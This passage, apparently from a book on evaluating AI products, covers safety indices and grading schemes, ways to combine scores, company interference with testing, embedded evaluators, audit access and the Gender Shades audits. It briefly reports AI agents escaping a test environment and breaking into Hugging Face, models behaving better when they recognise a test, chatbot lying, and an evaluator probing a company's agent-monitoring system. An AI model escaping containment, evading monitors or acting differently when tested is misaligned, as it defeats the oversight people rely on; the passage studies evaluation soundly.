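The institute also has policy aims of its own, since it exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. Some of its indicators give companies credit for cooperating with it or supporting its positions. One is for answering the institute's survey, and another is for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. A company that considers such a ban mistaken gets no credit on that indicator, however safe its products are.

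The effect on the ranking is small, though, because those are two of ten indicators in one of six domains. If reviewers weighted the ten equally, the two together could change an overall score by at most 0.14 points (4.3 × 2/10 × 1/6). That would be enough to lift OpenAI to a C+, but not to bring Mistral close to the leaders.

The existential safety domain matters more because it makes up a sixth of the score and, as the institute itself says, leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address the subject. Averaging the published letter grades for the other five domains would raise Anthropic to about 2.8, a B-. The order of the companies would stay the same, except for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were already almost level. The institute's priorities therefore lower the grades more than they change the ranking. A reader who doesn't share its concern about superintelligence can ignore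 the existential safety grades and still use the rest.

### Grades set against a reference system

Both indices grade companies, whereas AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots. It sends them prompts designed to elicit dangerous or otherwise undesirable answers and counts the share of responses that violate a written standard. Nobody has established what share is acceptable, so AILuminate compares each system with a reference system. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the reference combines the results of the two small open-weight models (under 15 billion parameters) that performed best on the benchmark.

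The grading rules come from MLCommons. The right-hand column applies them to an imaginary reference system that gives violating answers 2% of the time.

| Grade | Rule | Violations if the reference rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | More than 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | More than 3%, up to 6% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | 1% to 3% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times | Less than 1% |
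| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of responses, whatever the reference rate | Less than 0.1% |

If the testers write harder prompts next year, raw percentages would get worse, but grades set relative to a reference system should stay roughly comparable because the reference system will probably fail more often too.

The disadvantage is that "Good" means about as safe as the reference system, which may not be safe enough. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) notes that the grading is relative and not an absolute measure of safety. A grade can also change while the product stays the same. If better small models lowered the imaginary reference rate from 2% to 0.8%, a chatbot with a rate of 1.5% would drop from Good to Fair. With the reference rate at 2%, chatbots with rates of 1% and 3% would both be graded Good, although the second gives violating answers three times as often.

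A company that quotes its grade should therefore give the version and date of the test. MLCommons requires advertisers to state the version, the language, the exact system and the date they retrieved the result from its website, which may be later than the test date. Buyers also need to know what the test omits. Version 1.0 used single prompts in English and left out bias, which takes longer conversations to detect. A chatbot graded "Very Good" could therefore still treat men and women differently.

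### Labels that show each value separately

A label can rate a product on several values separately, without an overall grade. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) proposed an AI ethics label based on the VCIO (values, criteria, indicators and observables) model. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, turned the model into a specification, VDE SPEC 90012. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) sets out how to rate a product from A to G on each of five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. VDE (2022) took the scale from the energy labels on household appliances.

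The specification lets buyers decide how to balance the values. A hospital could insist on an A for privacy and accept a C for transparency, while a newspaper might want the reverse. The specification sets no minimum grade, but a company or government can add one.

An assessor builds up a grade from observables, which are things that somebody can check. One fairness indicator is whether the developer has metrics to track fairness. The developer gets a G for having none, an E for one and a D for several. A C requires metrics that match the developer's own definition of fairness throughout the product's life. The developer gets a B if it also worked out the metrics with the people affected, and an A if it documents them publicly too.

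This indicator shows the label's main weakness, because it grades whether the developer measures fairness and not the results. A face lock with very unequal error rates could earn an A. Energy labels work better because they depend on a physical quantity that any laboratory can measure, such as a fridge's electricity use.

The label also averages within each value, so it has the same weighting problem. Hauschke and Hildebrandt convert the grades A to G into scores from 0 to 6, where lower is better, and take a rounded average of the indicators under each criterion and then of the criteria under each value. Fairness has three criteria: fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and ecological sustainability. A product that got a G for the first and an A for the other two would average (6 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2, a C for fairness. A buyer who saw that C would be unlikely to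 guess that the developer had done nothing to check for discrimination.

The specification partly remedies this with what it calls negative anchor indicators, which describe necessary conditions. If a product gets a G on one of these, it gets a G for the whole criterion, whatever its ratings on the other indicators. This rule doesn't extend from the criterion to the value, so the C is still possible. Germany has since gained a newer quality standard for AI, and VDE's *MISSION KI* says that its test report shows how far a system complies and where it could improve.

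### Choosing a rule for combining scores

If a tester combines the results into one number, the rule for combining them can decide which product ranks first. For example, if assistant A scores 90 for privacy, 90 for fairness and 30 for honesty, and assistant B scores 65 for each, A ranks first by average score (70 to 65), but B ranks first if each product is judged by its lowest score.

| Rule | Product A | Product B | Winner |
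|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (90 + 90 + 30)/3 = 70 | 65 | A |
| Half the weight on honesty, a quarter on each of the others | 22.5 + 22.5 + 15 = 60 | 65 | B |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product of the scores) | 62 | 65 | B |
| Lowest score | 30 | 65 | B |

Equal weights are defensible when the tester has no good reason to put one property above another, and when strength in one can reasonably make up for weakness in another. But equal weighting means treating ten points of privacy as worth exactly ten points of honesty, which nobody has shown to be right. The average also depends on how many properties the tester counts. If the tester splits privacy into "data storage" and "data sharing" and A scores 90 on both, A's average rises to 75 although the product hasn't changed.

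Unequal weights need a reason based on how people will use the product. For an assistant that answers medical questions, giving honesty half the weight makes sense, because patients may act on false answers. For one that only sorts a user's private photos, privacy should probably count most. As with the choice of metric, the tester should publish the weights and the reason for them before seeing any results.

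Judging a product by its lowest score suits properties that every product must have, when high scores on other properties can't make up for a low one. NIST's remark about the weakest characteristic lends some support to this rule. But the rule ignores every score except the lowest, so it would rank product A equal to one that scored 30 on all three properties, and one unreliable test could decide the whole comparison. The geometric mean is a compromise because a very low score reduces it sharply, but the other scores still count.

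For most consumer products, setting a minimum for each property and then taking a weighted average is easier to defend than using any of these rules alone. With a minimum of 50, A would fail because of its honesty score, and only the products that passed would be compared on their weighted averages. The minimum has to be based on something other than the scores, such as a legal requirement or evidence of the point at which users are harmed.

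All of these rules also assume that a score of 30 means the same thing on every test, but the honesty test may be harder than the others. Suppose other assistants have scored 100 for privacy and fairness, but none has beaten B's 65 for honesty. If the tester expresses each score as a percentage of the best one so far, A gets 46 for honesty and B gets 100. With equal weights, B now wins by 76.7 to 75.4. Rescaling has reversed the ranking, as a change of weights could.

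The tester can also publish the separate scores and the weighting at which the ranking changes. If honesty has weight *w* and the other two properties share the rest equally, A's total is 90 − 60*w*, and B's is always 65. On the original scores, A comes first when honesty counts for less than about 42% of the total, and B comes first when it counts for more. A buyer can use this threshold without accepting the tester's opinion of how much honesty matters. No weights are needed when one product scores at least as high as its rival on every property and higher on at least one, because it can't rank lower under any of these averages.

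## Keeping the company from deciding the result

Publishing the weights lets readers check how a tester combined the scores, but not whether the company influenced those scores beforehand. The company may have forbidden a test that could embarrass it, tuned the product to the questions, or chosen the evaluator and removed parts of the report. Some of this is cheating, but much of it is ordinary business practice, and companies have real reasons for some of the limits they set.

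### Terms that forbid testing

In its May 2026 terms, Luma AI, which sells tools for making videos, forbids customers to "publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks* (2026). ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, counts clauses of this type on 281 platforms. But its examples include Tinder's rule against displaying phone numbers, so the count doesn't show how common bans on benchmarks are.

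Other companies restrict tests less directly, through rules on what customers may ask. Usage policies generally ban prompts that draw out hateful, dangerous or otherwise undesirable answers. A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot will give a teenager advice on self-harm has to send such prompts, and so breaks the rules whatever the chatbot replies. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that leading companies' terms prohibit independent research into most of the sensitive flaws in their products, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Reid Southen, a film artist and co-author of the paper, lost his Midjourney account after showing that the image generator could reproduce frames from films.

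Losing an account can end a researcher's other projects too. Longpre and his co-authors describe, from conversations with colleagues, researchers who wait for someone else to test a product first, choose milder tests, or share findings only with close contacts. This evidence is informal and can't show how much research never happened. But if it is even partly right, this caution distorts comparisons between products, because there will be the least public evidence about the faults that the terms forbid people to look for.

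Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer a safe harbour to researchers who test a product in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. The company would promise not to sue them (the legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (the technical one). Anyone caught asking for bomb-making instructions could then claim to be a researcher, so the proposal would let trusted universities or non-profits approve accounts, or give suspended researchers a transparent appeal. Either would be fairer than the access programmes that some companies run, in which the company picks the researchers. The paper reports a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into OpenAI's programme.

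More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter for a safe harbour in March 2024. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection, though some rewarded people who found security flaws. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommended safe harbours in January. That September, at least 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asked for protection against retaliatory lawsuits.

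A company might not win such a lawsuit. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that many of these terms are enforceable under American law. Copyright probably doesn't protect a model's outputs or weights, so the company may own nothing that it can license. It could sue for breach of contract instead, but federal copyright law can override state contract claims over material that copyright doesn't protect. The main federal laws on hacking and on bypassing copy protection offer little more help. Henderson and Lemley report that AI developers have suspended accounts, but that none has sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms.

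The Consumer Review Fairness Act, an American law of 2016, also weakens bans on publishing results. It voids standard terms that stop individual customers from publishing reviews or performance assessments, but it is less clear whether the Act would protect an organisation with a negotiated contract.

These arguments can't stop a company from closing a tester's account, because it can do that without going to court, and a small charity may not be able to afford even a lawsuit it would win. Henderson and Lemley concede that without enforceable terms, companies have fewer tools against people who misuse their models, and they want legislation to separate good uses from bad. Until then, a tester can save a dated copy of the terms and ask for written permission to send prompts they forbid, without revealing the questions or the test date. If the company refuses, the tester can report the refusal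 alongside the score.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers from Cohere and several universities reported that a few companies had tested many private variants of their models there and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

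This practice raises scores even if the variants are equally good. Suppose each variant's measured rating differs from its true rating by random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single variant is as likely to score too high as too low, but the highest-scoring of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. On the Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means voters should prefer a model about 53% of the time, so the company would appear to have a slightly better product when it had only tested more variants.

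A company can fairly reply that trying several versions and releasing the one people like is normal product development. The Arena's operators defended private testing and disputed parts of the paper, and Cohere has an interest in the matter because its models compete in the ranking. The effect of luck disappears if the ranking discards the private votes and collects new ones after release, but new votes don't help if the tested version isn't the one released. In April 2025 an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had tuned for conversation, took second place. The version Meta released to the public came 32nd when the Arena tested it.

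Companies can also learn what scores well on a particular test. The paper estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. At least part of a gain that large on one test comes from suiting that test's questions and voters, though the model might also have become more helpful in general.

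The same selection happens without a public ranking. If a company runs 20 fairness tests and advertises the three best results, its customers will overestimate the product even though the numbers are real. A tester can ask how many tests and variants the company tried. If the company won't say, the tester should leave out its figures and score only the version customers can buy.

### Questions the company hasn't seen

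A chatbot's training data may also include the test. Suppose a chatbot would get 60% of new questions right but has memorised the answers to 50 of the 200 in a benchmark. It will answer those 50 and 90 of the remaining 150 correctly, and score 70%. This can happen without cheating, because public benchmarks spread to websites that companies collect for training. New questions prevent this, but they don't stop models from behaving better when they recognise a test.

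Keeping some questions secret lets a tester measure the effect of memorisation. The tester writes 400 questions, divides them at random, publishes 200 and keeps the rest hidden. If a chatbot later gets 90% of the public questions right and 75% of the hidden ones, the gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 22. The random division makes it unlikely that the hidden half was harder, so the tester should report the hidden score as the main result.

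Hidden questions lose their value quickly, however, because once a tester types them into a chatbot, the company has them on its servers and may use them for training. NIST avoids this problem when it tests face recognition because developers send it their algorithms, but few companies will give a charity a copy of their chatbot. Testers therefore have to retire hidden questions after each round and write new ones, which is probably the largest recurring cost of an honest benchmark. Readers may also suspect the tester of changing the questions after seeing the answers. The tester can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic hash of the question file in advance. The hash reveals nothing useful about the questions, but it would no longer match the file if anyone edited it.

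If a company knows which account belongs to a tester, it can give that account a more cautious model or watch what the tester asks. The tester should pay for ordinary subscriptions or use volunteers' accounts, and should not use free access from the company for the main result. The tester can also put the same 200 prompts to a known account and to ordinary ones. If the known account gets two unsafe answers and the ordinary ones get 14, the gap is 6 percentage points, with an interval from about 2 to 10. That would be a good reason to investigate, though it wouldn't prove that the company had targeted the tester, since ordinary accounts may have different settings or histories.

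A company can prepare for an announced test and relax afterwards. Testers can prevent this by announcing that they will retest every product several times a year but keeping the dates secret. The company may still notice an unusual burst of similar questions, so it helps to spread the questions over several days and accounts.

### Who pays the evaluator

These precautions work when the evidence is in the product's answers. But an evaluator needs the company's cooperation to find out things like who watches recordings from Meta's glasses, because that evidence is inside the company. In most such evaluations, the company chooses the evaluator and often pays them.

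*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) compares AI companies paying their own evaluators with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to assess their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating, so the agencies had an incentive to be lenient. Investors relied on top ratings for securities that depended on risky mortgages. An evaluator of AI products who hopes for repeat business has the same incentive, even if nobody asks for a favourable report.

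UL Solutions, a commercial testing company, sells an evaluation meant for use in advertising. The company's *AI Model Transparency Marketing Claim Verification* describes a score out of 100 based mainly on what a manufacturer discloses about its data, the system's architecture and users' consent. A score above 50 earns a mark and a rating from Silver to Diamond. Lenovo was the first maker of AI computers to earn a Diamond. UL promotes the result as a rating of "transparency and trustworthiness", but like the Foundation Model Transparency Index, it mostly measures disclosure rather than conduct. Shoppers also can't tell from a missing mark whether a product failed or its maker never applied.

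Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certification to depend on outcomes. Their proposed certificate would combine a minimum standard of governance, independently verified evidence that a system benefits people, and a mark that buyers can recognise. A hospital would learn more from evidence of better patient outcomes than from a Diamond for disclosure. But such evidence takes longer to collect. A certifier funded by applicants' fees would also have the same incentive as the rating agencies, whether it checked outcomes or paperwork.

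Compulsory certification would at least stop companies from keeping weak products out of the test. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), a US government discussion of the idea, called compulsory certification of all AI systems impractical. It also noted the concern that licensing would favour companies that already dominate the market. A voluntary scheme avoids those problems but lets the companies with the most to hide stay out.

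A more ambitious arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's September 2026 promise to host such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. Within a week, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

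*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, although Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better. Accenture also uses Anthropic's coding tool more widely than any other customer. On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum letter said that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess, a condition Accenture appears to fail. Accenture may still do careful work, but outsiders will have more reason to doubt a favourable report from it than one from an organisation with less to lose.

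Non-profit evaluators can have financial ties too. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal donations. Transluce took nothing directly from AI developers, says it has done no paid evaluations, and refuses money that would give a funder editorial control. These are good rules, and few organisations publish such figures. Still, these donors could stop giving after a harsh report, which could cost Transluce up to 38% of its revenue.

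Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring AI companies to pay fees into a common fund, much as pharmaceutical companies pay fees that support the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials. A separate administrator would select, assign and pay the evaluators, who couldn't sell a company advice on fixing the faults they found. The fees need to be compulsory because companies could stop paying into a voluntary fund. Meta, for example, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions about users' posts, but the Board still depends on the company for further money.

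All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they may benefit from a well-funded market for evaluators. Their argument about who should choose the evaluator still holds, because an evaluator who gets the next job from an administrator has much less reason to please the company than one who gets it from the company.

US state laws have begun to create such a market. California will designate qualified verification organisations but doesn't require any AI company to use one, and Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers, which build the most advanced models, to undergo annual audits by auditors who are financially independent of them. These audits cover catastrophic risks, so they wouldn't check whether a hiring tool is fair to job applicants. Kalkar and colleagues criticise current plans for neglecting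 everyday harms such as unfair hiring.

### Who may publish what the evaluators find

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early trials of embedded evaluation. In March 2026, one person from METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators had six days on site, could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, and couldn't question the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public.

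METR later spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Research speed isn't an ethical property, but the study shows how a company can limit what even an evaluator with unusually good access publishes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI for the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

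METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's but much worse than being able to check for themselves.

The AI Evaluator Forum letter would allow companies to redact reports only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic could probably have defended many of its redactions as protecting intellectual property, so restricting the reasons might not have made much difference. But the time limit would eventually have required Anthropic to let METR publish the evidence.

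In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the terms. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

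Under another term, which may matter more, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But if an engineer says that a team skipped a safety check and left no record, OpenAI decides whether the public hears about it. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which would at least warn readers of a gap.

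Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls short of what Altman pledged. OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", selected for each assessment. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its role look more like contract work than public scrutiny. Before the agreement, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions.

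### How much access an audit needs

Evaluators can check many claims about AI products without working for the company that makes them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes experiments on when access to the inside of a model helps an auditor. The researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make, and how much it could see of the audited model's hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between a question and an answer.

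For the second and third tasks in the table, the score is the chance that the auditor finds a randomly chosen dishonest answer more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect auditor would score 1.

| Task | Models audited | Effect of more queries | Effect of more access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, if the auditor was large enough | Reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03 |
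| Detect when a developer passes off the answer to one query as the answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | No help without access; some help with it, up to about 100 queries | Raised the score from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Detect when a chatbot is lying | Four language models | Raised the score by about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | The first visible hidden layer added 0.13 on average, and each further layer 0.01 or less |

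The fairness result makes sense because the gap is a difference between outputs, which an outsider can see. Someone testing a hiring tool for bias should therefore ask the company for permission to send more applications before asking for access to the model's internals. In lie detection, access and data could partly replace each other. An auditor with 100 conversations and one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers. With both the hidden layer and 3,000 conversations, the score was 0.98.

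The second task models a company that deceives its auditor. The auditor did no better than chance when it saw only the final answers, because the developer had chosen false answers that looked plausible. An outside tester can defend against this more cheaply by buying an ordinary account. If the company doesn't know who the tester is, it can't easily give the tester different answers from other customers.

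These results suggest a direction but don't establish a rule for commercial products. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, with only five inputs each. In the third, even auditors with full access were unreliable on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. They averaged only 0.67 on these, compared with 0.99 on the kind they had trained on, and for some of the new kinds, more access lowered their scores.

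Auditors should also report how far they relied on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. If a company advertises an "independent audit" without giving the level, the audit could be anything from a short test through an API to months of work inside the company's offices.

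### The companies' reasons for limits

Companies limit access to protect security, privacy and trade secrets, and to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other details, including some about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used even API access to extract training data, copy a model's abilities into another model and find ways around safeguards. A product's logs may also contain customers' private conversations.

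Embedded evaluators pose a further risk because they may see secrets unrelated to their assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site, and requiring a waiting period before they can join a competitor. They also mention a less admirable concern, that evaluators will uncover something improper and expose the company to bad publicity or lawsuits. Companies may want to limit evaluators for that reason, but customers have no reason to accept it as a justification.

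The better reasons for confidentiality justify controlling who sees the evidence, but they rarely justify hiding the result. An evaluator could report, for example, that 3 in 1,000 sampled recordings from a pair of smart glasses showed an identifiable face after filtering. Publishing that rate would not expose anyone's recording and would give a competitor very little useful information. But an evaluator can reasonably withhold instructions for defeating a safeguard, at least until the company has fixed the flaw.

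Companies and evaluators will still disagree about particular documents. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting a company object to a request and offer an alternative, with an independent arbitrator making the final decision. If the evidence remained unavailable, the evaluator would report which claims passed, failed or couldn't be assessed. No such arbitrator exists yet, but testers can already report results this way. A company that won't show how it handles recordings should get "not assessed" for privacy, and testers shouldn't replace the missing result with an average when calculating an overall score.

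## Publishing results and finding out what they change

Testers publish results so that buyers can avoid the worse products and companies have a reason to fix them. The best-documented attempt is Gender Shades, an audit of software that guesses a person's sex from a photo. When researchers retested the same companies' products 15 months later, the products made far fewer errors. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from publication.

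### The first audit

Joy Buolamwini told a US House committee that face analysis software had failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask (*Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, 2019). To find out how common such failures were, Buolamwini and Gebru tested services sold to software developers by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose service is called Face++ (*Gender Shades*, 2018).

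Existing collections of test photos were inadequate because they included so few dark-skinned women, who made up 4.4% of the people in one US government collection. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with either mostly dark-skinned or mostly light-skinned populations. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers called the lower three points "lighter" and the upper three "darker". They ran the photos through the companies' APIs in April and May 2017.

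| Share of people whose sex the software got wrong | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A company that looked only at overall accuracy could have advertised a figure of about 88 to 94%. But MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* reports that two of the systems misclassified the gender of women with the darkest of the six skin types 46.5% and 46.8% of the time, close to the 50% error rate of random guessing.

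The photos from Europe were generally sharper than those from Africa, so poor images might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the South African portraits, which were of good quality and showed a wide range of skin tones. Microsoft's software made no errors on the men or the lighter-skinned women in this group, but it misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. Image quality is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, although the group included only about 27 lighter-skinned women. The researchers don't claim that skin colour itself caused the errors, since facial structure or hairstyle may also have differed from those in the companies' training photos.

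The audit covered only one task, posed portraits and two sexes, which the researchers assigned from names, titles and appearance. It can't show how the software treats transgender people or performs on blurred images from security cameras.

### What a result needs before publication

A published score should come with enough detail for a reader to repeat the test and judge whether the score still applies. The table lists the minimum detail to include, with examples from Gender Shades and its follow-up.

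| Part of the report | What to include | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | The company's exact words, or a statement that it made no specific claim | None of the three companies' documentation gave accuracy figures on standard tests of this feature |
| Product and date | Name, version, means of access and test dates | APIs, tested in April and May 2017 and again on 21 August 2018 |
| Data and method | Source of the test items, the scoring rule and what happens to missing answers | The follow-up left out photos in which the software found no face |
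| Uncertainty | Size of each group and a confidence interval | With about 270 darker-skinned women, IBM's 34.7% has a margin of about six percentage points either way |
| Company's reply | What the tester sent, when, and how the company answered | IBM supplied results for a newer version, which Buolamwini presented with her own |
| Planned retest | A date, and whether the test items will be new | The follow-up used the same portraits |

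Software that can't find a dark-skinned face, as happened to Buolamwini, makes no guess about the person's sex. If a tester leaves out such photos, this failure doesn't lower the software's score, so the tester should publish the share of missing answers for every group.

Testers should also write out the formula in words, because technical labels can mislead. The Gender Shades tables define the error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value". For women, that would normally be the share of "female" verdicts that were wrong, but the figures are consistent only if the error rate is the share of women whom the software called men. The headline results are still right, but someone who repeated the test using the usual definition would get quite different numbers.

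Readers also need to know about the testers' ties to the companies they test. Gebru did the work while she was at Stanford, but by the time the paper came out she had joined Microsoft, whose product scored best. Nothing suggests that this influenced the results, and the paper lists her new employer under her name.

### Whether to tell the company first

On 19 December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018. The companies had about seven weeks to check the findings and prepare a reply.

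This procedure comes from computer security, where researchers privately report a flaw and give the company time to repair it. With advance notice, a company can catch a tester's mistakes, such as a wrong setting, before they damage its reputation. Notice also lets a company that wants to fix the fault start sooner. IBM's chief scientist, Ruchir Puri, said he answered Buolamwini "pretty much right away" (O'Brien, 2019, *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*, Associated Press).

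Giving the company advance notice also has drawbacks. The company can send a lawyer's letter, prepare a publicity campaign, or change the product just before publication and call the results out of date. In computer security, the usual reason for keeping an unrepaired flaw secret is that publishing it helps attackers. That reason is weaker here because few people could exploit the news that software misjudges dark-skinned women, and the people affected can't protect themselves until somebody tells them.

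For most ethical faults, a fixed period of a few weeks between telling the company and publishing is a reasonable compromise. Instructions that would help people get around a safeguard should be held back longer. The tester should set the publication date in the first letter and not extend it merely because the company hasn't answered. The company needs the method and enough examples to check the result, but not the whole test set, which it could use to tune the product before a retest.

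### The follow-up and what it can prove

In August 2018, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of Toronto, tested the three products again. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades hadn't named. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) reports that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three companies that Gender Shades had named.

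| Error rate for darker-skinned women | May 2017 | August 2018 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | −30.4 |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | −19.3 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | −17.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.50% | Unknown |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.37% | Unknown |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of receiving the paper. IBM took 66 days, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and the largest improvements were for the group that the audit had singled out. The companies that had not been named still made errors about as often as the named companies had a year earlier. This is what one would expect if publicity had worked.

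These results do not prove that being named made companies improve, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Estimating the effect of being named requires subtracting the unnamed companies' improvement, which is unknown, from the named companies' improvement. If Amazon's error rate was 50% in 2017, it fell by about 19 points without any publicity, roughly as much as Microsoft's. If it was already 31%, Amazon made no progress.

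The timing is also less clear than the seven months suggest. The two measurements were 15 months apart, and the companies received the paper about halfway through that period. In February 2018 Puri told MIT News that IBM had been working on its new model for eight or nine months, so it must have started months before it received the paper. He said the model wasn't specifically a response to the paper, although IBM had taken up Buolamwini's questions and tried her benchmark.

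The unnamed companies were also an imperfect comparison group. Buolamwini and Raji chose Kairos because it had already responded publicly to the first audit, and Amazon because police were using its software. With only five companies, size or technical skill could also explain much of the difference between the two groups.

Publicity probably sped up the repairs, since two of the companies cited the audit. To measure its effect properly, a tester could examine 12 products, randomly choose six to name first, and test all 12 again six months later. But customers of the other six would spend those months using products the tester knew were faulty, which would be hard to defend if the fault were dangerous. A milder design is to test every product twice before naming any company. That would show how fast the products were already improving and make a sudden change after publication easier to interpret.

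### Amazon's objections

The follow-up came out in January 2019. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, attacked it in a blog post titled *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* (Rekognition is the product's name). Some of the post's objections were better than others.

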